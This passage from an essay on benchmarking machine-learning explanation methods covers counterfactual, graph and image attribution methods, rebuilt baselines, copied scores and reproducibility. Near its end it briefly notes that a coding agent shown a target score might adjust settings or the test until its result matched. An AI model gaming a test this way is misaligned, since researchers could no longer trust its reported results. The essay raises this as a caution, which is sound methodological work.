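| CFproto | 76.7% | 19 | 5.35 | 4.08 | 5.86 |
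| DiCE | 70.1% | 131 | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 |
| GeCo | 49.4% | 1.6 | 7.43 | 7.95 | 6.09 |

(The paper's text puts GeCo's coverage at 32.4%, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

If Brughmans and colleagues had dropped WIT and CBR for lack of code, only the bottom four methods would have remained as rivals. NICE(spars) outperforms all four in every column, and it also does so for the random forest. NICE would also have been the only method in the table to explain every decision.

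NICE does not beat WIT on every measure. WIT also explains every decision, and on plausibility it is level with NICE(none) and well ahead of NICE(spars). Brughmans and colleagues tried three other rank-based measures of plausibility, and WIT and NICE(none) were statistically tied on all of them. In their introduction, they write that other algorithms offer only one or two of three properties: complete coverage, use with any model, and speed. But WIT offers all three, and in the results section they name NICE and WIT together as the best options for general use.

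None of this is surprising, since WIT is nearly the same algorithm as NICE(none), except that it scales numerical features by their standard deviation and accepts neighbours that the model has misclassified. WIT is close to a trivial baseline because it only looks up the most similar person who got the other decision, so including it makes it easier to see what NICE adds. The copying step improves the average sparsity rank from about 5 to 1.4 but makes the counterfactuals somewhat less plausible. Requiring a correctly classified neighbour probably helps as well. When Brughmans and colleagues checked whether counterfactuals found for the neural network also flipped the random forest's decision, 94.3% of NICE(none)'s did, compared with 85.6% of WIT's. The gap was only about two percentage points when the classifiers were swapped.

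Rewriting CBR changed the paper's claims very little. CBR came last of the ten methods on plausibility for both classifiers and was not the strongest rival on any measure. But its ranks are hard to interpret because a method that finds no explanation gets the worst rank for that decision. CBR found none for 37% of the neural network's decisions and 52% of the random forest's. It never changes more than two features, so its mediocre rank on sparsity probably reflects these failures more than the explanations it did find. An error in the rewritten code could also have worsened its ranks.

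### A lenient significance test

Brughmans and colleagues treat two average ranks as significantly different if they are more than 0.151 apart. The standard formula for this threshold is

q √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where k is the number of algorithms, N is the number of separate rankings, and q is a constant, 3.164 for ten algorithms at the 5% level. The formula gives 0.151 when N is 8,000, which is 200 decisions on each of 40 datasets. That treats all 8,000 as independent. But the 200 decisions from one dataset come from the same model and the same training data, so a method that suits one of them will tend to suit the others.

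Counting each dataset once makes N 40 and raises the threshold to 2.14. NICE(spars) leads SEDC, the best rival on sparsity, by 1.74 for the neural network and 2.03 for the random forest, so neither lead would be significant. The best version of NICE would still have a significant lead on proximity, by 2.36 and 2.61 respectively. A threshold of 2.14 is probably too strict, because an average over 200 decisions varies less than a single ranking, but 0.151 is much too lenient. There may be fewer than 40 separate datasets, since four pairs on the list match exactly in size, number of features and class balance. For instance, "chess" and "kr_vs_kp" both have 3,196 records and 36 features.

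### A rival that was never on the list

A published list of exclusions covers only the methods that its authors considered as candidates. Brughmans and colleagues discuss MOC, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for counterfactuals that balance several goals, elsewhere in their paper, but they do not list it among the eight. This may be because its inventors had released code in R, and Brughmans and colleagues counted only code that works in Python when they listed candidates.

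Dandl, one of MOC's inventors, later ran the missing comparison with her colleagues. They wrote their own versions of NICE and WIT and tested them against MOC on six datasets, with five models per dataset and ten decisions per model. On average, MOC's counterfactuals changed fewer features and stayed closer to the original record than NICE's, while NICE's were closer to real training data. MOC did slightly better on a score that combines all three goals.

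This time Dandl and colleagues had an interest in NICE losing, and they had also altered it. They prefer methods that offer several counterfactuals, so they ran NICE with all three rewards and kept it running after the decision first flipped. Copying more features after that point makes an explanation longer, so the average result was probably less sparse than the single answer from the original NICE(spars). The test doesn't overturn the original ranking, but it shows that a rival missing from the table might have challenged NICE on sparsity and proximity, where its lead looked safest.

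*A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data* (Mazzine and Martens, 2021) describes a literature that already had dozens of algorithms. Under the even-odds assumptions of the opening section, if a method has eight rivals and beats the six it is tested against, it has a 7/9 (78%) chance of being the best of the nine. If it beats the same six but has 24 rivals, the chance falls to 7/25 (28%).

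### Shared libraries

Rewriting rival methods for every paper wastes effort, and several teams have tried to do the work once for everybody. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) built *CARLA*, a Python library, for this purpose. They argued that open-source code was so scarce that people chose counterfactual methods "primarily based on what is readily available".

CARLA has 11 entries, or eight methods if variants of the same method count once. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe them as popular and give no other selection rule, except that they left out methods based on causal models, which usually need a causal graph that nobody has in practice. They ran the methods on three datasets with a logistic regression and a neural network, and no method beat all the others. DiCE and two versions of AR changed the fewest features, CEM made the smallest changes overall, and Growing Spheres was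 the fastest. Although AR changed few features, its version for neural networks found a working counterfactual for only 28% of cases in one dataset and 7% in another.

The library mostly runs the official code, which was difficult to get working. Many repositories contained little more than installation notes and commands for reproducing the original paper's results, and didn't explain how to connect a different dataset or model. Several methods also couldn't handle a category with more than two values, so Pawelczyk and colleagues simplified the data for every method. A person's country, for example, became "US" or "non-US". Growing Spheres ran on this simplified data, although Brughmans and colleagues had ruled it out over categorical features. As a result of the simplification, methods that could handle detailed categories couldn't benefit from that ability.

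At about the same time, Mazzine and Martens published a benchmark comparing ten algorithms, covering different approaches, on 22 tabular datasets with nine metrics. (Martens also co-wrote NICE.) They too found no single best algorithm, and performance depended heavily on the dataset and the model.

The newest library, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), is much larger, with 14 methods and 18 datasets. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues describe the methods as widely used and rewrote some of them themselves, so a rival without code is no longer automatically excluded. All methods share the same data splits, models and metrics. Again, no method was best overall. DiCE changed the fewest features, CADEX stayed closest to the original record, and PPCEF and CCHVAE nearly always produced valid and realistic counterfactuals.

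The figure of 14 overstates the size of the comparison, because the methods do different jobs. The main test of explanations for single classification decisions compares seven methods. The tests for regression models and for groups of people compare two each, and the test for a whole population compares three.

PPCEF also comes from members of the same team. It uses a normalizing flow, a type of model that estimates how likely a record is, to keep its counterfactuals realistic. Furman and colleagues also measure plausibility with a normalizing flow, which probably favours PPCEF. Brughmans and colleagues had the same problem because NICE(plaus) uses the autoencoder error, which was also their measure of plausibility. They added four other plausibility measures to check that their results did not depend on that one.

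CEL also contains a second evaluation of CBR, listed there as SACE and credited to the same paper. Brughmans and colleagues ranked CBR last for plausibility, whereas Furman and colleagues concluded that SACE fits the data distribution best. The two experiments used different datasets and measures, and the penalty for missing explanations probably accounts for part of the difference. Still, two teams wrote code for what they describe as the same published method and reached opposite conclusions about its main strength, and a reader who saw only one of the two tables would have no reason to doubt its result.

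### Whether a library removes the selection

A shared library makes it much easier to run many baselines. An author who adds her method to CEL can compare it with the existing ones under equal conditions, without rewriting six rival methods herself. She then has much less excuse for testing against only one or two.

It does less to change which methods are available to compare. CARLA and CEL include methods because they were popular or widely used, and popularity partly reflects which methods had code, as it does with the usual baselines for LIME variants. The list does change, though, and only three of CARLA's eight methods are also in CEL: DiCE, CEM and the original method of Wachter and colleagues.

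Missing code can't explain some of the gaps in CEL. It omits NICE, which has had a public Python implementation since 2021. (The NICE in the library is an unrelated normalizing flow.) It also omits WIT, although Dandl and colleagues note that WIT often serves as a baseline because it is so easy to write. Without WIT, users of CEL can't check whether an elaborate method is more realistic than a simple look-up, the comparison that kept NICE from winning every comparison. MACE is also absent, although a reader could easily think it was included, because the list of methods cites the MACE paper as the source of CCHVAE, apparently by mistake.

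Authors can also inherit a comparison set without using a library. Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlowNet*, took their datasets and metrics from two earlier papers. They compared their method with the methods from those papers and four others, including DiCE, and claimed state-of-the-art performance at finding sparse and close counterfactuals. The six rivals do not include NICE, whose main strengths are sparsity and closeness. Leaving NICE out of the diversity comparison is arguably fair, since CounterFlowNet offers several different counterfactuals and the original NICE returns only one, but that does not justify leaving it out of the comparisons of sparsity and closeness.

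Libraries therefore reduce the selection caused by missing code, but their maintainers make the remaining choices. Those choices affect more papers than any single author's do, so they need at least as much justification. Brughmans and colleagues gave specific reasons for each exclusion from their list of eight, so a reader can work out that Growing Spheres could have run on ten of the datasets and that MACE was the rival most worth worrying about. Readers can't check "widely used" in the same way. Maintainers could fix this by publishing a list of the methods they considered and left out, with a reason for each.

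## Graph explainers and recommender systems: baselines run from rebuilt code

The NICE paper rewrote two rivals, WIT and CBR, that were simple enough to code from scratch. Many explanation methods are harder to rebuild, and a rebuilt method may score low either because the method is weak or because the copy is faulty. For example, in research on graph neural networks, several teams have tested the same two explanation methods on the same artificial data and published very different scores.

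### Two ways to find the edges that matter

A graph neural network takes a network of linked items as input. In a molecule, for example, the items (nodes) are atoms and the links (edges) are chemical bonds. In each layer, every node collects messages from its neighbours and updates its own description. The model then uses the final descriptions to make a prediction, such as whether the molecule causes mutations in bacteria. An explanation is usually a small part of the graph that accounts for the prediction.

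Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, proposed what they describe as the first general method for finding that part. GNNExplainer gives every edge an adjustable weight, runs the weighted graph through the model, and searches for the weights that minimise

−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X)

where y is the model's prediction, A records which nodes have an edge between them, X holds the features of the nodes, and M contains the adjustable numbers. The function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids of numbers entry by entry. Extra penalties keep the explanation small and push the weights towards 0 or 1. The method can also learn a similar mask for the node features. It has to repeat the whole search for every prediction.

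*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) replaced the repeated search with a single neural network trained on many predictions together. To score the edge between nodes i and j for a prediction about node v, the method, PGExplainer, takes the model's internal descriptions of all three nodes as input and outputs one number. Once trained, it needs no further search, and on one dataset it took 11 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 651 for GNNExplainer. Luo and colleagues also claimed that it was more accurate than GNNExplainer on all six of their datasets, by up to 24.7%.

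They measured accuracy on graphs with a planted answer. BA-Shapes, designed by Ying and colleagues, is a random network of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached. The model predicts whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside all of them, and the edges of the house count as the correct explanation. The score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen house edge gets a higher importance than a randomly chosen other edge. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The houses determine the labels, but a trained model may not use every edge of a house. The same objection applies to any answer key drawn from the data.

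### Old scores beside new ones

Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with only two baselines because many explanation methods cannot run directly on graphs. GRAD uses gradients, and ATT uses the attention weights of a model that has them built in. ATT therefore explains a different model than GRAD and GNNExplainer do. GNNExplainer was more accurate than the baselines by 17.1% on average, and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid, a dataset made by attaching small grids to a tree.

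Luo and colleagues used the same four datasets for predictions about nodes, and they seem to have copied the older methods' scores instead of running those methods again. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) notes that they reused the gradient method's score of 88.2%. The other scores probably came from the same place, because both of Ying and colleagues' percentages can be recovered from Luo and colleagues' table. GNNExplainer's gain over the two baselines, averaged across the four datasets, comes to 17.1%, and its gain over GRAD on Tree-Grid comes to 43.0%. (ATT was the stronger baseline on Tree-Grid, and GNNExplainer's lead over it was only 31%.)

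If so, PGExplainer's wins on these datasets come from comparing its new runs with old runs of GNNExplainer, on separately trained models. Retraining the model can change the scores by more than the claimed improvement. On BA-Shapes, Luo and colleagues reported 0.963 for PGExplainer and 0.925 for GNNExplainer. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* trained a new model, on which GNNExplainer scored 0.99. PGExplainer might have improved on that model too, so this doesn't reverse the ranking, but a lead of 0.038 is not convincing when a new model raises the baseline by 0.065.

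*DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduces a later rival, GFlowExplainer, and reports new results for both older methods, averaged over ten runs. The table sets these beside the scores Luo and colleagues published. One heading in the later paper labels its figures accuracy, but the caption and text label them AUC, the measure Luo and colleagues used.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, 2020 table | GNNExplainer, 2023 table | PGExplainer, 2020 table | PGExplainer, 2023 table |
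|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.742 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.708 | 0.945 | 0.884 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.540 | 0.987 | 0.574 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.907 | 0.673 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.742 | 0.499 | 0.926 | 0.133 |
| MUTAG | 0.727 | 0.498 | 0.873 | 0.843 |

PGExplainer beats GNNExplainer on all six datasets in the older table and on four in the newer one. GNNExplainer's scores are all lower in the newer table than in the older one, and on two datasets it does no better than guessing.

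The strangest figure is PGExplainer's AUC of 0.133 on BA-2motifs, a dataset where the model must distinguish graphs containing a house from graphs containing a ring. Luo and colleagues had reported 0.926, with a standard deviation of 0.021 over ten runs. A random ranking would score about 0.5, so 0.133 means that PGExplainer ranked the edges nearly backwards. Reversing its ranking would give 0.867. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the new model recognising the rings and ignoring the houses, but an author should recheck the code before publishing a score that far below chance.

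*DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* highlights GFlowExplainer's improvement over similar methods on Tree-Cycles and BA-2motifs, the two datasets where PGExplainer fell furthest below its original score. It acknowledges that GFlowExplainer's lead over the runner-up is small on BA-Shapes and MUTAG, where PGExplainer came close to its original score. GFlowExplainer may still be the better method, and the comparison also includes DEGREE, a stronger rival that scores 0.902 on Tree-Cycles. But GFlowExplainer's lead over PGExplainer depends heavily on which of PGExplainer's two sets of scores is right.

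### Reruns that disagree with each other

Two teams that invented neither GNNExplainer nor PGExplainer ran both methods on BA-Community with the same kind of score, and their results disagree about which is better. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey with its own experiments, tested several methods on BA-Shapes and BA-Community. It found PGExplainer less promising than its original results, in line with an earlier reproduction, and GNNExplainer came first on BA-Community. In the 2023 table, PGExplainer leads GNNExplainer there by 0.176.

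Small features of the model can change how explanation methods rank against each other. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compares how well these methods rank a node's neighbours by importance. When the model had self-loops (an extra edge from each node to itself), GNNExplainer came first in every case and PGExplainer was worst in almost all. Without self-loops, PGExplainer rose to second, behind GNNExplainer.

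Doubts about reproducibility go back to the paper's acceptance. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), where the paper appeared, praises its strong empirical results and asks Luo and colleagues to ensure that others can reproduce the work. They released their code, but it uses TensorFlow, while many researchers use PyTorch, the other main programming framework for neural networks.

Holdijk and colleagues (2021) rebuilt PGExplainer in PyTorch for a reproduction study, using both the paper and the official code, and found that the two were inconsistent in places. With such inconsistencies, a version built from the paper alone may not be the method that produced the published scores. Researchers checking those scores should therefore follow the code, even though it may implement something the paper doesn't describe. Those testing the paper's idea could reasonably follow either, but have to tell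 readers which version they ran.

### A benchmark that relied on the rebuilt code

Others soon used the rebuilt version as a baseline. In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) compared seven methods that look for a part of the graph sufficient to produce the model's prediction, and four that look for a small change that would reverse it. They took the code for PGExplainer and GNNExplainer from Holdijk's repository and adapted it to their own models, although both methods have official code. They were not promoting a method of their own in this benchmark, so they had less reason than most authors to favour one.

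Kosan and colleagues measured sufficiency for seven methods, meaning the share of graphs for which the model makes the same prediction when given only the explanation. No method was best on every dataset. They recommend GNNExplainer or a newer method, RCExplainer, and report that PGExplainer was consistently worse than the baselines they compared it with.

This doesn't directly contradict Luo and colleagues, who scored PGExplainer on whether it found planted shapes. Sufficiency also suits GNNExplainer, as Kosan and colleagues point out. GNNExplainer is optimized to preserve the model's prediction on the graph it is explaining, which is close to what sufficiency measures, while PGExplainer has to apply what it learned from other graphs.

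PGExplainer was much more stable than GNNExplainer. Kosan and colleagues ran each method three times with different random starting points, kept the ten highest-ranked edges, and measured the overlap between runs. On IMDB-B, a set of networks of film actors, the overlap between two runs of GNNExplainer was 0.18 or 0.19, or about three shared edges out of ten. For PGExplainer it was between 0.67 and 0.76, or eight to nine shared edges. Someone who needs consistent explanations might prefer PGExplainer despite its lower sufficiency.

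The benchmark doesn't show how much of PGExplainer's low sufficiency comes from the method itself, because the rebuild, the adaptation to new models and the choice of settings could all have lowered it. Further studies that use the same repository would inherit any bug in it, so an independent rebuild or a run of the official code would be more informative.

Official code can also produce a result that its authors would dispute. CF² can search for a sufficient part of the graph, for a change that reverses the prediction, or for a mixture of both, controlled by a setting called α. The CF² paper set α to 0.6 and reported that CF² beat an older method, CF-GNNExplainer. Kosan and colleagues used the repository of one of the CF² authors but set α to 0, to test only the search for reversing changes. CF-GNNExplainer then did better in eight of nine comparisons (three datasets, each with three measures).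 On Tree-Grid, 93% of the edges CF-GNNExplainer changed belonged to the planted shape, compared with 14% for CF².

They had expected an α of 0 to help CF² at this task. When it didn't, they looked for the cause and concluded that another part of the method's objective, which favours simple explanations, was outweighing α. Their choice was reasonable, and they disclosed both it and the conflict with the earlier paper. But the result is for CF² at a setting its inventors did not use for their own claim, so it does not count as a failure to reproduce that claim.

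Some rival methods need more than a change of settings. SubgraphX returns pieces of a graph instead of a score for each edge. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* left it out of the accuracy comparison, stating that its output could not be converted into edge scores. Kosan and colleagues converted it anyway. They took SubgraphX's 20 best pieces for each graph, added one point to an edge whenever it appeared in a piece, and rescaled the totals. This allowed them to include SubgraphX in their comparison, but its inventors did not design the conversion, so a poor score might reflect that step rather than the method itself.

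SubgraphX was also slow. It took about 26.5 hours to explain 435 molecules from one dataset, and at that speed all 4,337 would have taken 11 days. Kosan and colleagues therefore ran it only on the test graphs and warned that this could bias the results. They also omitted other methods from the results on datasets where those methods ran out of memory, so the comparison set varied between datasets even with working code for every rival.

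### Reproductions of single papers

Several teams have rebuilt or rerun a single graph explainer, with better results than the history of PGExplainer might suggest. Mahlau, Berg and Kayser, in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, rewrote SubgraphX and compared it with GNNExplainer. They reproduced the main claims on MUTAG, a set of molecules, but lacked the computing power to match the original's scale. One of those claims was that SubgraphX runs at a "reasonable" speed. The original paper did not define the term, so they took it to mean at most ten times slower than GNNExplainer. Rebuilding a method often involves this kind of decision, and a team that picked a lower limit could have reported a failure.

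*[Re] Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework* reports that the main findings held for T-GNNExplainer, which explains models of networks that change over time. Chatupanyachotikul and colleagues, in *[RE] GNNBoundary*, tested GNNBoundary, which generates graphs close to the boundary between two of a model's decisions. They found that it worked reliably in certain settings but was highly sensitive to its hyperparameters (the settings a user chooses before running it) and sometimes failed to converge on a solution.

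Because of that sensitivity, an author who uses GNNBoundary as a baseline could write correct code, choose the wrong settings and get a score far below what the method can achieve. Neither she nor a reader could discover the problem by checking her code for bugs.

These reproductions cover methods that somebody chose to check, so we can't use them to estimate how often a rebuilt explanation method works. That would require a study that tries to rebuild every method in a large set of explanation papers, and none seems to exist. The LIME survey, for example, ran none of its 48 variants. The best figures come from other parts of machine learning.

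### How often a rebuild succeeds

Edward Raff published the largest count of this kind in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). He tried to implement 255 machine-learning papers, published from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the original code even where it existed. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. By that standard, he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

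Raff's 63.5% reproduction rate doesn't establish that about a third of rebuilt baselines are wrong. If each of six rebuilt rivals had an independent 63.5% chance of matching its paper, all six would match only 7% of the time. But Raff's failures include papers whose claims were false or whose results depended on luck, and a correct rebuild of those would fail too. They also include methods he couldn't get working at all, which an author would normally leave out of her table. He chose papers that interested him, not a random sample, and he was probably more persistent than someone who needs a sixth baseline before a deadline.

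His figure is more useful as a warning that a paper's text may not be enough to rebuild its method. An experienced programmer working from the description alone failed more than a third of the time. When an author reports reimplementing a rival method from its paper, readers have good reason to ask whether she reproduced the published score.

In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) looked for neural recommenders published at leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 12 whose results they could reproduce, mostly by running the original code. They then compared these with simple baselines whose settings they had chosen carefully, such as a method that recommends whatever similar users liked. The baselines outperformed 11 of the 12 neural recommenders.

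The reproducible papers reported their own scores correctly, or nearly so, but their choice of baselines was flawed. This is much more serious than omitting a few rivals, because the missing baselines were old, easy to program and needed little compute. The audit covers only methods that were successfully reproduced, so it provides no evidence about the rest, though there is no obvious reason to expect those to be better.

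Researchers can test a recommender system fairly directly by hiding some of the items that a user chose and checking whether the system recommends them. Explanation methods lack such a direct test. If recommender researchers went years without noticing that simple methods performed better, even with this test, explanation research could easily have the same problem, though not necessarily at the same rate.

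### How a weak baseline spreads

A faulty baseline usually spreads to later papers. Suppose a method properly scores 0.90, but an author's rebuilt version of it scores 0.75. Her new method scores 0.80, so she publishes it as an improvement. A second author copies the 0.75 into his own table and beats both methods with 0.85. A third takes the second author's code, which includes all the baselines, and publishes a method that scores 0.88. Each paper reports progress over the last, but all three new methods score below the original method's correct 0.90.

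The reuse of GNNExplainer's scores shows how easily copying can begin. A score copied from table to table comes to look like a fixed property of the method, even though retraining the model can change it. Nothing suggests that Luo and colleagues copied a number incorrectly, and using the published score also avoided a bad rerun of GNNExplainer.

Besides inspecting six unofficial versions of the recommender GRU4Rec (see the opening section), Hidasi and Czapp compared them with the official version on five public datasets. The unofficial versions were generally less accurate, in some cases by a wide margin. Anyone who used one as a baseline was therefore testing against a weaker version of GRU4Rec, probably without knowing it. Such errors tend to persist because authors have little reason to look for bugs in a baseline that their own method already outperforms.

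### Coding agents and the price of a missing baseline

AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, could make rebuilding a rival method much less work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests agents on a similar task, reproducing each of 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. It breaks the papers into 8,316 small requirements and gives partial credit for writing correct code, getting it to run, and obtaining the right results.

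The best agent in the original test earned 21.0% of the credit on average. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and coding models have improved greatly since, so neither figure predicts how today's agents would perform. The human result is still useful because it shows that even specialists fell well short of a full reproduction in that time.

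An author also usually needs only a working version of the rival method, not a reproduction of every experiment in its paper, and many explanation methods are short programs by machine learning standards. Now that an agent can help write the code, "no public code" is a weak excuse for leaving out a simple method such as WIT. An agent could also write the program for a method like SubgraphX, but it would still take a long time to run unless the agent found a faster way to do the same computation, and that faster version would need checking.

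Coding agents make it much easier to write code, but they help far less with checking that it is correct. They may even make checking less likely, because an author can now add ten rebuilt baselines to a table without reading any of their code. Such a table looks more impressive than one with two verified baselines but may be weaker evidence.

The most useful check on a rebuilt baseline is to reproduce the rival's published score, using the original data and settings, before running the rebuilt code on anything new. A rebuilt PGExplainer should score about 0.926 on BA-2motifs. If it scores 0.133, the researcher has to find out why, and if she can't, she should print both numbers. An agent doing the rebuilding should not see the target score, since it could keep adjusting the settings or the test until the number matched.

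Two versions of a method can have matching averages and still produce different explanations. If the official code runs, even slowly or only on its own dataset, the author can give both versions the same trained model and inputs and compare the explanations directly. For graph explainers, this means checking that both versions rank the edges in nearly the same order. Methods that involve chance normally vary between runs, and GNNExplainer varies a great deal, so the author can check whether the rebuilt version differs from the official one by more than the official version's own runs differ from each other.

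If there is no official code, the author can build a small test case with a known answer, such as a model built to depend on a single edge, and check whether the rebuilt method finds it. She can also send the rebuilt code and its scores to the rival method's inventors before publication, since they know which details their paper left out and have a strong incentive to look for bugs.

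## Image attribution: why scores cannot be copied from one paper to another

Researchers who don't want to rebuild a rival method can copy its score from an earlier paper, as Luo and colleagues seem to have done with GNNExplainer. Copying is especially tempting in research on image classifiers, because many papers use the same two metrics on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The metrics test heatmaps, which most attribution methods for images produce and which give each pixel a number for its importance. But "deletion" scores from two papers may not be comparable, because the column heading leaves out several choices that researchers make when they run the test, and each of them can change the score.

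### One heatmap, four deletion scores

The deletion metric applies the deletion test from the opening section to pixels, using the model's output for the predicted class. The insertion metric starts from a black or blurred image and restores the original pixels, most important first. A good heatmap makes the output rise quickly, so higher scores are better for insertion, while lower scores are better for deletion.

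Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, compute either score as

(1 / (K + 1)) Σ yₖ / y_full

where K is the number of steps, yₖ is the output after k steps (with k running from 0 to K), and y_full is the output for the intact image.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a picture a score of 10 for "dog" and 2 for "wolf", and a heatmap ranks four patches of the picture. As the program blacks out the patches one at a time, the dog score drops to 4, 2, 1 and 0. Dividing the five dog scores, including the original 10, by 10 and averaging them gives a deletion score of 0.34. The table compares this with the results of three other ways of running the test on the same heatmap. The wolf score stays at 2 throughout.

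| How the researcher runs the test | Output as a share of the original, step by step | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Black patches, one at a time | 1.00, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Blurred patches, one at a time | 1.00, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Black patches, two at a time | 1.00, 0.20, 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Black patches, one at a time, with softmax | 1.00, 0.88, 0.50, 0.27, 0.12 | 0.55 |

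Blurring a patch leaves some of the dog's colour and outline, so the output falls less than it does when the patch is black. Removing two patches at a time raises the weight of the intact image, which always counts as 1, from a fifth to a third. Larger steps also make mistakes harder to detect, because a heatmap that ranked the first two patches in the wrong order would still score 0.40.

Softmax is the last operation in most classifiers. It turns the scores for all the classes into probabilities that add up to 1, and with two classes the probability of "dog" is

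e^dog / (e^dog + e^wolf)

After the first patch is removed, the dog score has fallen by 60% but is still 2 points above the wolf score, so the probability of dog is 0.88.

Softmax can even change which of two heatmaps does better on the test. Suppose a second heatmap ranks a different patch first, and blacking out that patch lowers the dog score only to 7 but raises the wolf score to 7. The second heatmap does worse on the dog score, which falls to 7 instead of 4, but better on the probability of "dog", which falls to 0.5 instead of 0.88. Both versions of the test are valid. The raw score suits a researcher who wants to know what counted towards "dog", and the probability suits one who wants to know why the model ranked "dog" above "wolf".

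### A comparison table rebuilt from scratch

Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when they introduced SAMP, one of a group of attribution methods called path methods. A path method moves from a reference input to the actual image in small steps. At each step it multiplies the change in each pixel by the model's gradient for that pixel, and the sum of these products over all steps is the pixel's importance. Integrated Gradients, the best-known path method, moves in a straight line. SAMP instead changes a few pixels at a time, picking those that should raise or lower the output the most, which concentrates importance on fewer pixels.

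They found the results in earlier papers "quite distinct" from one another, so they copied none of them. They reimplemented every method, fixed bugs in the public code and took the output before the softmax. Their paper doesn't list the bugs, so readers can't tell which older results the same bugs may have affected.

The new scores are on a different scale from scores based on probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, an improved version called SAMP++ has a deletion score of −0.899. That score would be impossible with the softmax, because probabilities are never negative. If Zhang and colleagues had copied a rival's score from a paper that kept the softmax, the difference between the two methods' scores would have been meaningless.

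Rerunning every method removed the mismatch between papers, but it didn't make the test neutral. SAMP adds or removes pixels to change the output as fast as possible, which is very close to what the insertion and deletion metrics reward. Its scores also depend on its reference inputs. The deletion metric fills removed pixels with black, and the insertion metric starts from a blurred image. When SAMP used black and blur as its two reference inputs, it scored 1.130 for insertion on ImageNet. With black for both, it scored 0.779, and with two other choices it scored 0.743 and 0.681.

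Five of the eleven older methods in the main results table, including LIME, score between 0.849 and 0.898 on that test. SAMP's lead on insertion therefore depends on giving it the same blurred image that the metric uses. SAMP's step size differs between the two experiments, but it leads in both with the matched pair. On the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the right object, the older method RISE was right 87% of the time and SAMP++ 81%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test favours coarse heatmaps like those of RISE, but their own main test may have the opposite bias.

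### Signs and outputs

SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients over many noisy copies of an image. It ranked last of the thirteen methods on CIFAR-10 in that table, by both metrics, but in another benchmark from the same year it was among the best at locating the pixels that mattered.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) introduced the second benchmark in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They retrained classifiers on pictures with a hidden trigger, such as a faint watermark, and a false label, so that adding the trigger to a picture switched the model's decision. An attribution method that explains the false decision should point to the trigger. To test this, they replaced each method's highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean picture and measured how often the model still made the false decision. They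 also measured how much of the trigger lay among these pixels.

Before ranking the methods, they varied two choices that papers often treat as details. One was whether to keep the signs of the numbers in a heatmap, where negative values usually mark pixels that counted against the class. Keeping the signs puts strongly negative pixels at the bottom of the ranking, while taking absolute values puts them near the top. Methods based on plain gradients, including SmoothGrad, did better with absolute values on all three datasets. The choice made little difference to Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces coarse heatmaps.

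Zhang and colleagues ranked pixels by attribution in descending order, which suggests that they kept the signs. That may largely explain why SmoothGrad came last, although the two teams also used different models and tests. A SmoothGrad score copied from their table would include any disadvantage from that choice.

The other choice is whether the method explains the raw score or the probability. Grad-CAM and its relatives generally did better with probabilities, and path methods did better with raw scores. The difference shrank as the number of classes grew.

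Yang and colleagues then gave each family of methods its own settings for the final comparison. This avoids putting a family at a disadvantage with unsuitable settings, but they chose the settings partly by looking at results on the same benchmark. They also left out a correction that consistently improved the path methods, because it doesn't work for the other families. That is defensible if the aim is to treat all the methods alike, but less so if the aim is to run each at its best.

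### Comparing methods at the same layer

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) reports a larger mismatch in how researchers usually run these methods. A neural network processes an image in many layers. The early ones respond to edges and colours, and the last ones to larger things, such as a dog's face. Researchers normally apply Grad-CAM to the last layer, so it explains only the small part of the network after that layer. They apply Integrated Gradients to the pixels, so it has to explain the entire network, which is much harder.

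To measure the effect, Rao and colleagues joined four images from different classes into a two-by-two grid. They used only images that the model classified with at least 99% confidence. For a method explaining one of the four classes, the score is

positive attribution inside the correct cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect heatmap scores 1, and one that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25.

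When Rao and colleagues ran each method at its usual layer, Grad-CAM looked far better than Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, whose noisy heatmaps put almost as much attribution outside the correct cell as inside it. When they ran all three at the last layer, the other two did about as well as Grad-CAM. At the input pixels, Grad-CAM did very badly. Most of its apparent advantage therefore came from the layer where it was run. This held for all seven networks they tested.

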